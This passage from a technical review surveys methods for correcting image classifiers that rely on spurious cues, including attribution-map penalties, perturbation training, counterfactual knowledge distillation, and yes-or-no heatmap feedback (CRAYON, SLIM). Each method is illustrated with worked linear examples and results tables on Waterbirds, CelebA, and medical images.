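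They then tried Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training and validation image. With boxes on a random 1% of the training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with L1, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the task was to name the background and the boxes were used to mark the bird as irrelevant, the Energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%.

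These gains came without any minority images, but they are small compared with what the features probably allow. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained an encoder without minority images, and it reached 89.9% after they refitted its last layer. The comparison is rough because they used a different network and several hundred group-labelled images.

A shortage of boxes doesn't seem to be the main reason for the small gain. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, had an exact outline for each of their 20,000 training images. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. They then compared penalties on the attribution map with a much simpler method that uses the same outlines to add a copy of each image with everything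 outside the object replaced by a plain colour.

| Use of the outline | Largest average gain in accuracy when the cue is random |
|---|---|
| Penalty on the attribution map | 1.6 points |
| Extra copies showing only the object | 4.8 points |

The penalties raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average, more than the plain copies did. Different methods therefore produced the largest improvements in the maps and in the classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues tuned each method's strength using its accuracy on images with random cues, which a user with only biased data could not do, so even these modest gains are somewhat optimistic.

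In the linear example, the two methods work equally well. A copy without a background has $b=0$, so fitting it requires $w_o=1$, and fitting the original image then requires $w_b=0$. The gap must come from how deep networks differ from the linear model. In a deep network, the gradient at an image does not determine the output for an image with another background.

The penalties acted on input gradients, and they clearly improved other gradient-based maps. They did much less for maps that measure how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden. This also suggests that training changed the gradients more than the network's dependence on the background.

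The gap is even wider for chest X-rays. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia in a set where 90% of the positive images had been taken from one direction, front or back. The relation was reversed in the validation and test images. They measured how much each network's input gradients overlapped with boxes around the signs of pneumonia, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

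| Training method | AUC on test images | Overlap of map and box |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask (penalty on the gradient of the difference between the two class scores) | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Training on images with the pixels outside the box shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The AUC of standard training is below 0.5 because the direction now points to the wrong answer. When direction and disease were unrelated in all the sets, it was 0.76. GradMask produced the best maps and a classifier no better than guessing. ActDiff produced the best classifier, with maps slightly worse than those of standard training. It penalises the distance between the features of an image and those of a copy with shuffled surroundings:

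$$\lambda\,\big\lVert z(x_{\text{shuffled}})-z(x)\big\rVert_2$$

ActDiff compares the network's responses to two inputs and does not use a saliency map. Viviano and colleagues used the reversed validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so images that broke the pattern partly influenced these results.

Heatmap quality tracks accuracy in models that were not trained to produce good heatmaps. In *Attention IoU* (2025), as the share of Waterbirds training images with a matching background rose from 50% to 100%, Grad-CAM heatmaps shifted from the bird to the background and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. A heatmap is therefore a reasonable way to spot spurious reliance in such models. Once the loss includes the heatmap, however, a network can improve it while still relying on the spurious cue, so a better heatmap is no longer good evidence that the correction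 worked.

### A blank map on a model that uses only the background

The main objection to the penalty is that a gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. Take the two-number example again, with $o$ and $b$ both equal to $+1$ or $-1$ in training, but let the model be curved:

$$f(o,b)=\frac{3b-b^3}{2}$$

This model ignores the object. It outputs exactly 1 when $b=1$ and $-1$ when $b=-1$, so it fits every training image. Its gradient with respect to the background is $\frac{3}{2}(1-b^2)$, which is zero at both values. The output changes from $-1$ to 1 between them, where there are no training images. The attribution map is therefore blank over the background and the penalty is zero, but the model misclassifies every waterbird on land.

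In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) studied Gaussian processes, a family of flexible curves. They proved that the fitted function's output can still change with an irrelevant feature even if its gradient along that feature is zero at every training point. Their lower bound on this change is small only if the function is very smooth overall. But forcing a network to be that smooth can prevent it from learning fine distinctions it needs to recognise the object.

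Their alternative is to change the marked region during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big]$$

The mask $m_n$ is 1 in the irrelevant region and 0 elsewhere, so the change $\epsilon$ affects only that region. No pixel may change by more than $\kappa$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the altered image's loss. The maximum corresponds to the allowed change that most increases this loss.

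In the curved example, the size of $\kappa$ decides whether this works. With $\kappa=0.1$, even the worst change only lowers the output from 1 to about 0.98, which hardly registers. With $\kappa=2$, the permitted changes include moving $b$ from 1 to $-1$, which reverses the answer, so a model that uses only the background can no longer be right on every altered image. A second theorem by Heo and colleagues makes the same point more generally. The change in output has the upper bound

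$$2C\,r\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

where $r$ measures how quickly the fitted function can vary, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible change in the irrelevant feature and $f_{\max}$ the largest output. $C$ is the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any possible input to one that the model already handles well. Better training on altered regions shrinks $C$, so the bound can be tight without extra smoothing.

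No one can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network. Heo and colleagues approximated it in three ways: by adding random noise, by searching for the worst change in small steps along the gradient, and by calculating guaranteed limits on the output, one layer at a time. The last method is practical only for small networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy on three tasks.

| Training method | Digits with a decoy half | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
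|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise in the marked region | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Search plus gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

For the digits and leaves, the "groups" are the classes. The leaf test also favours the perturbation methods, because its images had a plain background and those methods had learned to ignore changes to the background.

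The skin-lesion figures need a closer look. As in the skin images of Le and colleagues, only benign lesions have a coloured patch, and the masks cover the patches. The test of whether a model reads the lesion itself is how well it separates benign from malignant when neither has a patch:

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Malignant | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
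| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Search for the worst change | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Search plus gradient penalty | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

In training, the absence of a patch is evidence for "malignant". A model that stops using this cue will call more patch-free lesions benign, which raises accuracy on the benign ones (first column) and lowers it on the malignant ones (second column). Most of the worst-group gain comes from this shift. The mean, which measures how well the model tells the lesions apart, fell under the gradient penalty and rose by about two points with the combined method.

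Training with random noise in the marked region works poorly when that region is large. Heo and colleagues show why with a linear model that has $D$ irrelevant inputs, each equal to the correct answer, and one relevant input with noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs, the weight on the relevant input is $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, this weight is 0.5 for ten irrelevant inputs and 0.01 for a thousand. Independent noise cancels out when the model averages over many pixels, so the model can still use a large background to predict the answer.

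Searching for the worst change is also harder in a large region, which helps to explain the jump to 95.8% on the digits, where half of each image is a decoy. The gradient penalty alone had made the network insensitive to nearly everything in these images. Its typical gradient in the decoy half was tiny, but still 26% as large as in the digit half. With the guaranteed limits, the ratio fell to 5%, but the gradient in the decoy half was thousands of times larger than with the gradient penalty. These two methods have opposite weaknesses, and combining them reached 95.0%.

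The choice of fill for the marked region also matters. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a chest X-ray model with a part that responded to text printed in the corner of the image. Covering the text with uniform grey increased attention to the lungs but also to the corner, because the grey patch stood out. Filling the area with realistic tissue texture reduced attention to the corner in 158 of 200 images. Viviano and colleagues avoided a fixed artefact by reshuffling the surrounding pixels each time. CAIPI trains models on altered copies of images. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lists it alongside the penalty of Ross and colleagues as another way to use a corrected heatmap.

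### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and mix information among all of them, so a map of the final patches is even weaker evidence of which pixels mattered. Dembinsky and colleagues repeated their tests on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet. It relied less on the cues from the start, so there was less to correct, but the pattern was the same as in the convolutional network.

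In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) report much better results from a penalty on the relevance map. They fine-tune trained ImageNet models on 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes. A language model lists typical parts of each class, such as a long beak, and a segmentation model finds them in the image, so no person has to draw the regions. The loss raises relevance on those parts, lowers it elsewhere, and holds the model to its original predictions. The relevance map comes from AttnLRP, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant.

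| ViT-B | ImageNet | ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | ImageNet-A (photographs on which standard models fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5% | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Map guided by whole-object outlines | 80.3% | 41.7% | 24.1% |
| Map guided by parts | 82.6% | 42.3% | 26.1% |

Accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A improved about as much for classes left out of the fine-tuning as for those included, so the model did not just memorise the 1,500 images. The advantage of parts over whole outlines is less certain, because it is only two points, while Elisha and colleagues' figures for their method with this model on ImageNet-A range from 24.1% to 27.8% across experiments.

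On ImageNet-A, nearly all of the gain from the masks came from lowering relevance outside them. Removing the term that does this reduced accuracy from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the term that raises relevance on the marked parts made no difference. Removing the term that preserves the original predictions reduced accuracy to 18.0%.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Dembinsky and colleagues. AttnLRP may be a more faithful map than the input gradient. The benchmarks also differ, since ObjectNet and ImageNet-A do not isolate a known cue. In the same experiments, a method that used explanations to alter the training images performed almost as well as the map penalty. On objects that software had rotated, the original ViT-B scored 40.3%, compared with 50.7% after training on the altered images and 52.2% with the map penalty.

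A stricter design removes the outside region instead of discouraging its use. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, the first stage selects regions and the second classifies the image from those regions alone. Nothing outside them can affect the second stage, so the faithfulness problem does not arise there. A selector trained only to help classification may still pick out the water, so the model is also trained with losses that favour coherent object parts. Ross and colleagues had preferred a soft penalty because human marks can be inaccurate. If a hard mask wrongly excludes the beak, the classifier cannot use it at all.

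### Cues that overlap the object

All of these methods assume that the cue and the object occupy different pixels. Suppose instead that a pixel on the bird has the value $x=u+c$, where $u$ comes from the bird's markings and $c$ from a colour tint that happens to go with the class. Then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}$$

Any penalty on this pixel reduces the response to the markings and the tint equally, and leaving it unmarked permits both. Altering the background doesn't help either, because the tint is on the bird.

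Dembinsky and colleagues' results on tinted images confirm this. Copies showing only the object worked well against the corner square and backgrounds strongly correlated with the class, but less well and less consistently against the tint. The map penalties were more competitive on the tinted images, mainly because the object-only copies had lost their advantage.

Size is another such cue. If photographers took gulls from close by and songbirds from far away, even a perfect outline of the bird preserves its size. Signs of gender in CelebA portraits raise the same difficulty. X-rays can have the problem even when the mask looks sensible. Viviano and colleagues tested the detection of enlarged hearts in images from two hospital systems, using a single circular mask to exclude the edges of every image, which requires almost no annotation. GradMask then raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.74, far below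 the 0.93 that standard training reached when hospital and disease were unrelated. Zech and colleagues had found that most individual regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so much of the cue probably remained inside the circle. No boundary in the image separates cues of this kind from the object, so the correction has to act on the encoder's features, for instance through a penalty on a concept direction.

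## Adding counterexamples that a person has judged

Penalties on attribution maps leave the training images unchanged, with water behind nearly every waterbird. Adding counterexamples corrects the data itself. A counterexample is a training image in which the spurious cue is changed or scrambled but the correct label stays the same, such as a gull with a forest behind it. Once the training set contains enough of them, the cue hardly predicts the label, and standard training gives it little weight. Teso and colleagues divide correction methods into those that update the data and those that add a term to the loss. Changing the data works with any classifier, including one without gradients, but it requires a source of altered images and correct labels for them.

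### Randomising what a person marks as irrelevant

CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed, adds explanations to active learning:

1. Fit a classifier to the labelled images.
2. Pick an informative unlabelled image and compute the classifier's prediction.
3. Use LIME to estimate how much each part of the image contributed to that prediction.
4. Show a person the image, the prediction and the important parts. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label. If it is right but depends on irrelevant parts, the person marks those parts.
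5. For each marked part, make $c$ copies of the image with that part randomised or replaced, and add them to the training set under the same label.
6. Refit the classifier and repeat.

If someone marks the lake and the sky behind a gull and $c=5$, the correction adds ten images, five for each region. The model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, so Teso and Kersting suggest showing them only after some rounds of ordinary labelling.

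The earlier two-feature example shows how quickly such copies weaken a cue. In that example, the cue matched the label in 95% of images and had a weight of 2.94, while the core feature had a weight of 2.20. If every image gains $c$ copies with a random cue, the cue matches the label in a fraction $(0.95+0.5c)/(1+c)$ of the enlarged set. With four copies, that fraction is 59%, and the cue's weight falls to $\ln(0.59/0.41)=0.36$. The core feature keeps its weight because the copies do not change it. Making 40 copies of one image in ten has the same effect in this simple model, although in practice the copies would repeat the same few birds.

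The effect of a counterexample depends on what replaces the part. One option Teso and Kersting list is to take the replacement from another training image of the same class. This would do little against a strong cue, since the copy would usually show a gull in front of a different lake.

Like the mask penalties, CAIPI works only when the cue occupies its own part of the image. A generative model can also change properties that don't, such as an object's size or a tint.

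### Altering an image until the classifier changes its answer

A visual counterfactual is a version of an image that differs from the original as little as possible but gets a different answer from the classifier. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search for one as

$$\arg\min_{\tilde x}\ d(x,\tilde x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(\tilde x)<0\ \text{ and }\ \tilde x\in\mathcal{M}$$

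where $x$ is the original image, $\tilde x$ the altered one, $d$ a measure of distance, and $f$ the classifier's score, which is positive for the original class. $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. Without that last condition, the search tends to find an adversarial example, in which faint noise changes the classifier's answer but a person sees no difference. The software therefore works through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. It changes the image in small steps that favour the other class, and the generative model suppresses changes that would look unrealistic.

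Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, studied a model that sorts rat ovarian follicles into primordial and growing ones, which toxicologists have to count. Growing follicles have more layers of granulosa cells, but they are usually larger too. Heatmaps did not match the biological criterion, but they didn't reveal what the model used instead, so the researchers turned to counterfactuals. Counterfactuals for a classifier trained on the same follicles made primordial ones bigger without adding cells, which suggested that size was the cue.

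### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the correction method in the same paper, turns such images into training data:

1. Train the classifier in the standard way, and train a generative model on the same images.
2. For each image, pick another class as the target and alter the image until the classifier predicts that class.
3. Show a person the original and the altered image side by side, and ask whether the true class has changed.
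4. If it has not, the image is a "false counterfactual": only a cue changed. Add it to the training set with its original label.
5. If the class did change, the image is a "true counterfactual". The 2023 version adds it under the new label, while later versions discard it.
6. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat if necessary.

Training the classifier on an image right at its decision boundary would have little effect, so the 2023 software keeps changing the image until the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.8.

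A linear example shows why the false counterfactuals end up in the minority groups. Let the score for "waterbird" be $0.2\,o+0.8\,b$, where the object value $o$ and the background value $b$ are both 1 for a gull on water. Suppose the software has to lower the score from 1 to $-0.7$. The smallest change that does this moves each value in proportion to its weight, so $o$ falls to 0.5 and $b$ to $-1$. The picture still shows a gull, but now on land. The person only has to say that the class has not changed, without naming the background as the cue, and the image joins the rarest group with the label "waterbird".

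If the software had changed the bird as well, the result would be a landbird on land, which is already the largest group. Delzer and Bender discard true counterfactuals for this reason. But the argument gets weaker as the classifier improves. With weights of 0.8 on the object and 0.2 on the background, the same search ends at $o=-1$ and $b=0.5$, a landbird on water. This true counterfactual is also a rare kind of image, so discarding it wastes a useful example.

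This procedure doesn't require any images in the minority groups at the start. In 2023, Bender and colleagues tested it on CelebA portraits with hair colour as the label and one of three artificial cues: the opacity of a copyright tag, the brightness of the whole image, or a colour tint. When the cue matched the label in every training image, accuracy on a test set with a random cue was as low as 50%. CFKD clearly improved accuracy for all three cues, including brightness and tint, which a mask can't isolate because they affect every pixel.

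### Measured gains

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested a newer version on five tasks in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. The table shows average group accuracy.

| Task | Cue | Before | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
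| Is the person blond? | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Does the tissue contain a tumour? | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Is the follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

The first four tasks had 1,000 images each and a correlation of 0.96 between cue and label. With balanced classes, the cue contradicts the label in 2% of the images, or 20 per task. CFKD beat the other correction methods in the study on every task except tumour detection. The follicle gain may be smaller than it looks, because Delzer and Bender report the same accuracy after correction but 72.5% before it.

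The verdicts behind this table came from an oracle, a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, rather than from a person. Using an oracle makes large experiments possible, but it also gives the classifier indirect access to better data. CFKD improved accuracy even when the cue had no relation to the label. Bender and colleagues suggest that it was correcting for other, unknown cues. A simpler explanation is that a classifier with only 1,000 training images benefits from many more examples with good labels. Part of the gain in the table may therefore have little to do with the cue.

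The gains were smaller for classifiers built on UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images. On the tumour task, CFKD raised a linear classifier on UNI's features from 70.6% to 75.2%. The small network trained from scratch started much lower but ended higher, at 78.7%.

### Feedback accuracy

CFKD also needs a way to choose the best round of retraining. Validation accuracy favours models that use the cue, and average group accuracy requires group labels. Bender and colleagues instead use feedback accuracy:

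$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

$N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of counterfactuals made from validation images, and $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number in which the judge agrees that the class has changed. If the judge agrees that 30 out of 100 altered gulls look like landbirds, feedback accuracy is 30%. It should rise as the classifier relies more on the bird.

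In the 2023 experiment with brightness as a perfect cue, validation accuracy fell while feedback accuracy and accuracy on the unbiased test set rose together. On images of colorectal tissue, with the strength of a stain as the cue, feedback accuracy and unbiased test accuracy peaked in the same round, while validation accuracy peaked in a different one. These are only two cases, but they support using feedback accuracy over validation accuracy. However, measuring feedback accuracy requires someone to judge a new set of validation counterfactuals after every round.

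### Human, oracle, mask and random verdicts

To find out how much the source of the verdicts matters, Bender and colleagues ran one round of CFKD on the squares with four kinds of "teacher":

- The human teacher looked at each pair of images and decided whether to add the altered one.
- The oracle teacher compared its own prediction for the altered image with the classifier's, and added the image if they differed.
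- The mask teacher used an outline of the small square. It computed $\sum_d |x_d-\tilde x_d|\,M_d$, where $M_d$ is $1$ for pixels on the square and $-1$ elsewhere, so the sign shows whether more of the change fell on the square or outside it.
- The random teacher tossed a coin for each image.

The first three all improved the classifier, the oracle most. The random teacher reduced it to guessing.

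The random control shows that the generated images do not help by themselves. With the random teacher, the harm from wrong labels outweighed any benefit from extra variety. But random verdicts are a weak baseline, and a more informative control would keep the original label on every altered image, with no human judgment. If a classifier relies almost entirely on the cue, almost all its counterfactuals are false, so this rule would nearly always be right. Human verdicts should matter more when the classifier uses both the cue and the core feature, because its counterfactuals are then a mix of true and false.

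The test was also fairly easy. The correlation was 0.6, so the cue contradicted the label in about 20% of the images instead of 2%, and people can easily tell a dark square from a bright one. The 2023 paper tests a harder correlation, with brightness perfectly predicting the hair colour label, but hair colour is also easy to judge. Human and oracle verdicts gave similar results in that test. Neither experiment shows how well people do when the class is hard to recognise.

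The mask teacher needs one outline per image and no judgments of generated pictures, but it has a weakness common to masks. If the software enlarges a follicle, much of the change falls on the follicle itself, so the formula may count it as a real change of class.

### How many verdicts it takes

| Experiment | Judge | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Follicles (2023) | Person | 300, in three rounds of 100 |
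| CelebA with artificial cues (2023) | Oracle | Up to 2,500, in five rounds of 500 |
| The same with a perfect cue | Oracle | Up to 6,000, in twelve rounds of 500 |
| Tasks with 1,000 images (Delzer and Bender) | Oracle | About 4,000, in one round |

The follicle experiment is the only one in which a person corrected a model that relied on a naturally occurring cue. After the 300 verdicts, the counterfactuals changed the granulosa cells instead of the follicle's size. Bender and colleagues had no unbiased test set for this experiment, so they could not measure how much accuracy improved.

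Delzer and Bender made four counterfactuals for each training and validation image. At five seconds each, a person would need about five and a half hours to judge all 4,000. Group labels for the same 1,000 images would take a quarter as many judgements, but they would only identify the 20 minority images already there, whereas the additional work in CFKD produces new ones.

The 2023 paper also describes a way to judge many images at once, which takes less effort. Software places counterfactuals with similar changes close together on a two-dimensional map, and the person draws boxes around clusters in which the wrong thing changed. In the brightness experiment, this worked about as well as judging images individually. It depends on the map separating right changes from wrong ones, which is less likely when the classifier uses many different cues.

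The oracle was only 91% accurate on hair colour, partly because some people in CelebA are bald or wear hats. CFKD still worked, so it evidently tolerates some wrong verdicts.

### Counterfactuals without human verdicts

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, dispense with the judge altogether. They draw a target class $\tilde y$ at random for each image $x$ and look for the altered image $x'$ that minimises

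$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,\ell(x',\tilde y)-\tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y)+\beta\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_0$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes the classifier predict $\tilde y$. The third rewards images that look typical of the target class, as measured by an estimated density $\hat q$, and the last counts the changed pixels. The constants $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. A new classifier is then trained on the altered images, with the target class as the label even when that label is wrong.

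This labelling is the opposite of CFKD's. If the software altered a gull until the classifier predicted "landbird", CFKD would add the picture as a waterbird, while Sadiku and colleagues would add it as a landbird. Their approach can work because the target labels are random. Neither the original bird nor the original background predicts the target label, so the new classifier can learn only from the alterations.

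| Training images | Waterbirds, overall accuracy | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial examples (three kinds) | 86.0% to 88.6% | 56.6% to 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Sadiku and colleagues give no theoretical reason why the plausible alterations tend to change the bird rather than the background. The penalty on the number of changed pixels may explain it, since repainting a forest changes more pixels than altering a beak. If so, the method would work less well against a small cue such as a copyright tag.

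The 11-point gain is also less impressive next to other baselines. In experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, standard training reached 74.9% accuracy on the worst group, and DFR, which uses group labels, reached 92.9%. On SpuCoAnimals, where indoor and outdoor scenes are the cue for small and big dogs, Sadiku and colleagues report an advantage over adversarial examples but not over standard training.

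*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) uses the training label instead of a person's verdict. Its method, SCGS, collects training images that the classifier gets wrong and uses a heatmap to find the region that led to each wrong answer. Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, then keeps that region and redraws the rest to match the correct label. If the classifier mistakes a dog on a bed for a cat because of the bed, SCGS generates more pictures of dogs on beds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 69.6% on CelebA.

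SCGS starts from a classifier's mistakes, and a network that fits its training set perfectly, like the one Sagawa and colleagues trained, makes none on that set. The method also assumes that the label is right and the highlighted region is spurious. But Waterbirds contains western meadowlarks labelled as waterbirds. If a classifier correctly calls one a landbird, SCGS could keep the meadowlark and paint a waterbird around it, an error that a person looking at the picture would notice.

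As with masks, the person mainly contributes information that the training data lack. When background and bird always agree, Sadiku and colleagues' method can only follow whatever preference its penalties happen to create, and SCGS has no exceptions to learn from. A person's judgment that a gull on land is still a waterbird establishes that the label depends on the bird rather than the background.

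### Where the generator fails

CFKD can only correct a fault that the generator manages to show. Bender and colleagues repeated three of their experiments with other generators:

| Task | Uncorrected | SCE | FastDiME | DiME | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 94.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.6% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 79.4% |
| Tumour | 55.3% | 78.7% | 50.8% | 48.4% | 55.3% |

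SCE, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, is the group's generator. It searches using a smoothed copy of the classifier so that it doesn't stop at small irregularities, and it blocks changes it has already used so that a second counterfactual has to change something else. In the separate study of generators, Bender and colleagues found that ACE changed the classifier's answer for 3.4% of the squares, compared with 100% for SCE and 2% for SCE without the smoothing.

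However, a method that often changes the classifier's answer can still produce unhelpful counterexamples. On the tumour images, DiME changed the answer 93% of the time, but only 45% of those images also changed the answer of a second network trained to imitate the classifier. The others probably exploited quirks of the first network. SCE changed the classifier's answer just 53% of the time, but all of those images also changed the second network's answer. If a person sees no difference between the original and the altered picture, they will correctly say that the class is unchanged, but their judgement is wasted because it only adds a near-duplicate from the same group to the training set.

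FastDiME raised accuracy on the squares to 88.1% in one study but made the classifier slightly worse in the other. Results with one generator, or even one configuration, may not carry over to another.

Even SCE failed on a version of the tumour task in which the hospital was a cue in only one of the two classes. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals, some of which changed the cells and others the colour, and found them plausible. Without a pathologist's knowledge, Delzer and Bender couldn't tell which images were faulty or what to adjust.

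The generator also learns from the same biased images as the classifier. If every waterbird in the collection is on water, a generator that reproduced the collection exactly would never draw one on land. To turn a gull on water into a "landbird", it would change the bird and the background together. The person would accept every image, so a classifier that used only the background would have a feedback accuracy of 100% and would not be corrected. CFKD avoids this only when the generator can recombine features of its training images. The experiments with perfect correlation used simple cues that varied continuously, such as brightness and opacity, which are probably easier to change separately than a man's face or a forest.

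A person has to judge more counterfactuals when there are more classes, because each counterfactual moves an image towards one particular class. Each image has one possible target if there are two classes and nine if there are ten. With four counterfactuals per target, 1,000 images would need 36,000 verdicts for ten classes and 796,000 for the 200 species in CUB. Limiting the targets to classes that the model often confuses would reduce these numbers, but it would miss any cue shared by two classes that the model rarely confuses.

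## Cheaper feedback through verdicts, sentences and concept directions

Correcting a model with counterexamples or masks can take thousands of judgements or drawings. Two ways to reduce this work are to ask people quicker questions and to apply each answer to many images. Most of the methods below still change the model through a heatmap penalty or a refit on balanced data, but they require less work from people.

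### Yes or no to a heatmap

In *CRAYON*, Lee, Payani and Chau replaced drawing with a yes-or-no question. Their classifier detected smiles in a version of CelebA where most people with black hair smile and most people with blond hair do not, so it relied partly on hair. Participants saw each portrait with its Grad-CAM heatmap applied as transparency, so the parts that influenced the classifier stayed visible and the rest faded. They then said whether they could tell if the person was smiling. The usual red overlay had worked badly in a pilot because it hid what people had to judge.

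Three people judged each portrait. Lee and colleagues counted the heatmap as relevant if all three answered "yes" and as irrelevant if at least two answered "no". They left out portraits with two "yes" answers and one "no". They required fewer votes for "irrelevant" because some participants said yes whenever any part of the face was visible, even an ear.

Let $M$ be the original heatmap and $M'$ the heatmap during retraining, each divided by its largest value. The loss adds one of two terms for each judged image:

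$$L_{\text{relevant}}=\sum_{i} M'_i\,(1-M_i),\qquad L_{\text{irrelevant}}=\sum_{i} M'_i\,M_i$$

Suppose the original heatmap is 1 on the hair and 0 everywhere else. If people say no, attention on the hair adds to the loss, but attention on the mouth or on the wall behind the person does not. If the heatmap is instead 1 on the mouth and people say yes, attention anywhere else adds to the loss. "Yes" verdicts therefore give more information about where the model should look.

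An experiment with computer-generated verdicts supports the same conclusion. Worst-group accuracy rose from 28.3% to 62.1% with only the relevant term, to 42.8% with only the irrelevant term, and to 74.4% with both. However, the relevant term had 100 times the weight of the irrelevant term, which may explain part of the difference.

CRAYON can also use feedback on neurons, the 2,048 features that feed the last layer. For each neuron, three people each see one image patch that activates it strongly and say whether the patch indicates a smile. The software removes any neuron that doesn't get a yes from all three, then retrains the last layer.

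| Smile classifier | Verdicts | Worst group | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0 | 32.6% | 73.7% |
| Heatmap verdicts | 1,000 | 80.6% | 89.0% |
| Heatmap verdicts | 20,200 | 82.3% | 89.8% |
| Neuron verdicts | 2,048 | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| Both kinds | 3,048 | 82.9% | 89.8% |
| Both kinds | 22,248 | 87.5% | 90.4% |

The full set of verdicts raised worst-group accuracy by 54.88 points. Each verdict combines three answers, so the full set required about 67,000 answers from 2,875 participants. The first 1,000 heatmap verdicts added 48 points, and the other 19,200 added less than two. The number of neuron verdicts can't be cut as much, because the method needs nearly all of them to be fully effective.

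On Waterbirds, the combined method raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 60.8%, using verdicts computed from the bird outlines. A penalty based on bounding boxes reached 51.3%, and one based on full outlines reached 41.0%. Yes-or-no verdicts can therefore work as well as drawings, but all three results are far below what Kirichenko and colleagues got from a few hundred group labels.

### Extending each verdict to similar images

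CRAYON applies each verdict to one image. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, extend it to the image's neighbours:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way and compute a heatmap for every image.
2. Weight each image's features by its heatmap, and arrange the images on a two-dimensional map so that those with similar weighted features are close together.
3. Divide the map into clusters. For the image nearest the centre of each cluster, ask a person whether the heatmap highlights the right thing.
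4. Spread the answers across the map to estimate how likely each heatmap is to be right, and discard the images whose heatmaps are probably wrong.
5. For the remaining images, use the heatmap-weighted features to describe the object and the reverse weighting to describe its surroundings. Cluster both, then select a subset that shows each kind of object in varied surroundings.
6. Train the network on this subset, or use it to refit only the last layer.

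In step 5, the number of images from object cluster $c$ is

$$n_c=N\,\frac{d_c}{\sum_{k} d_k}$$

where $N$ is the size of the subset and $d_c$ the average distance of the cluster's images from its centre. With a budget of 100 images and three clusters whose average distances are 1, 2 and 2, the method takes 20, 40 and 40 images. It then uses the same rule to divide each cluster's allotment among the kinds of surroundings. Varied clusters get more images, but nothing guarantees equal numbers from the four groups.

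The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the number of human verdicts in brackets.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | SLIM on training images | SLIM on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 89.6% | 89.1% (120) | 91.0% (40) |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 87.3% | 89.4% (200) | 89.4% (70) |
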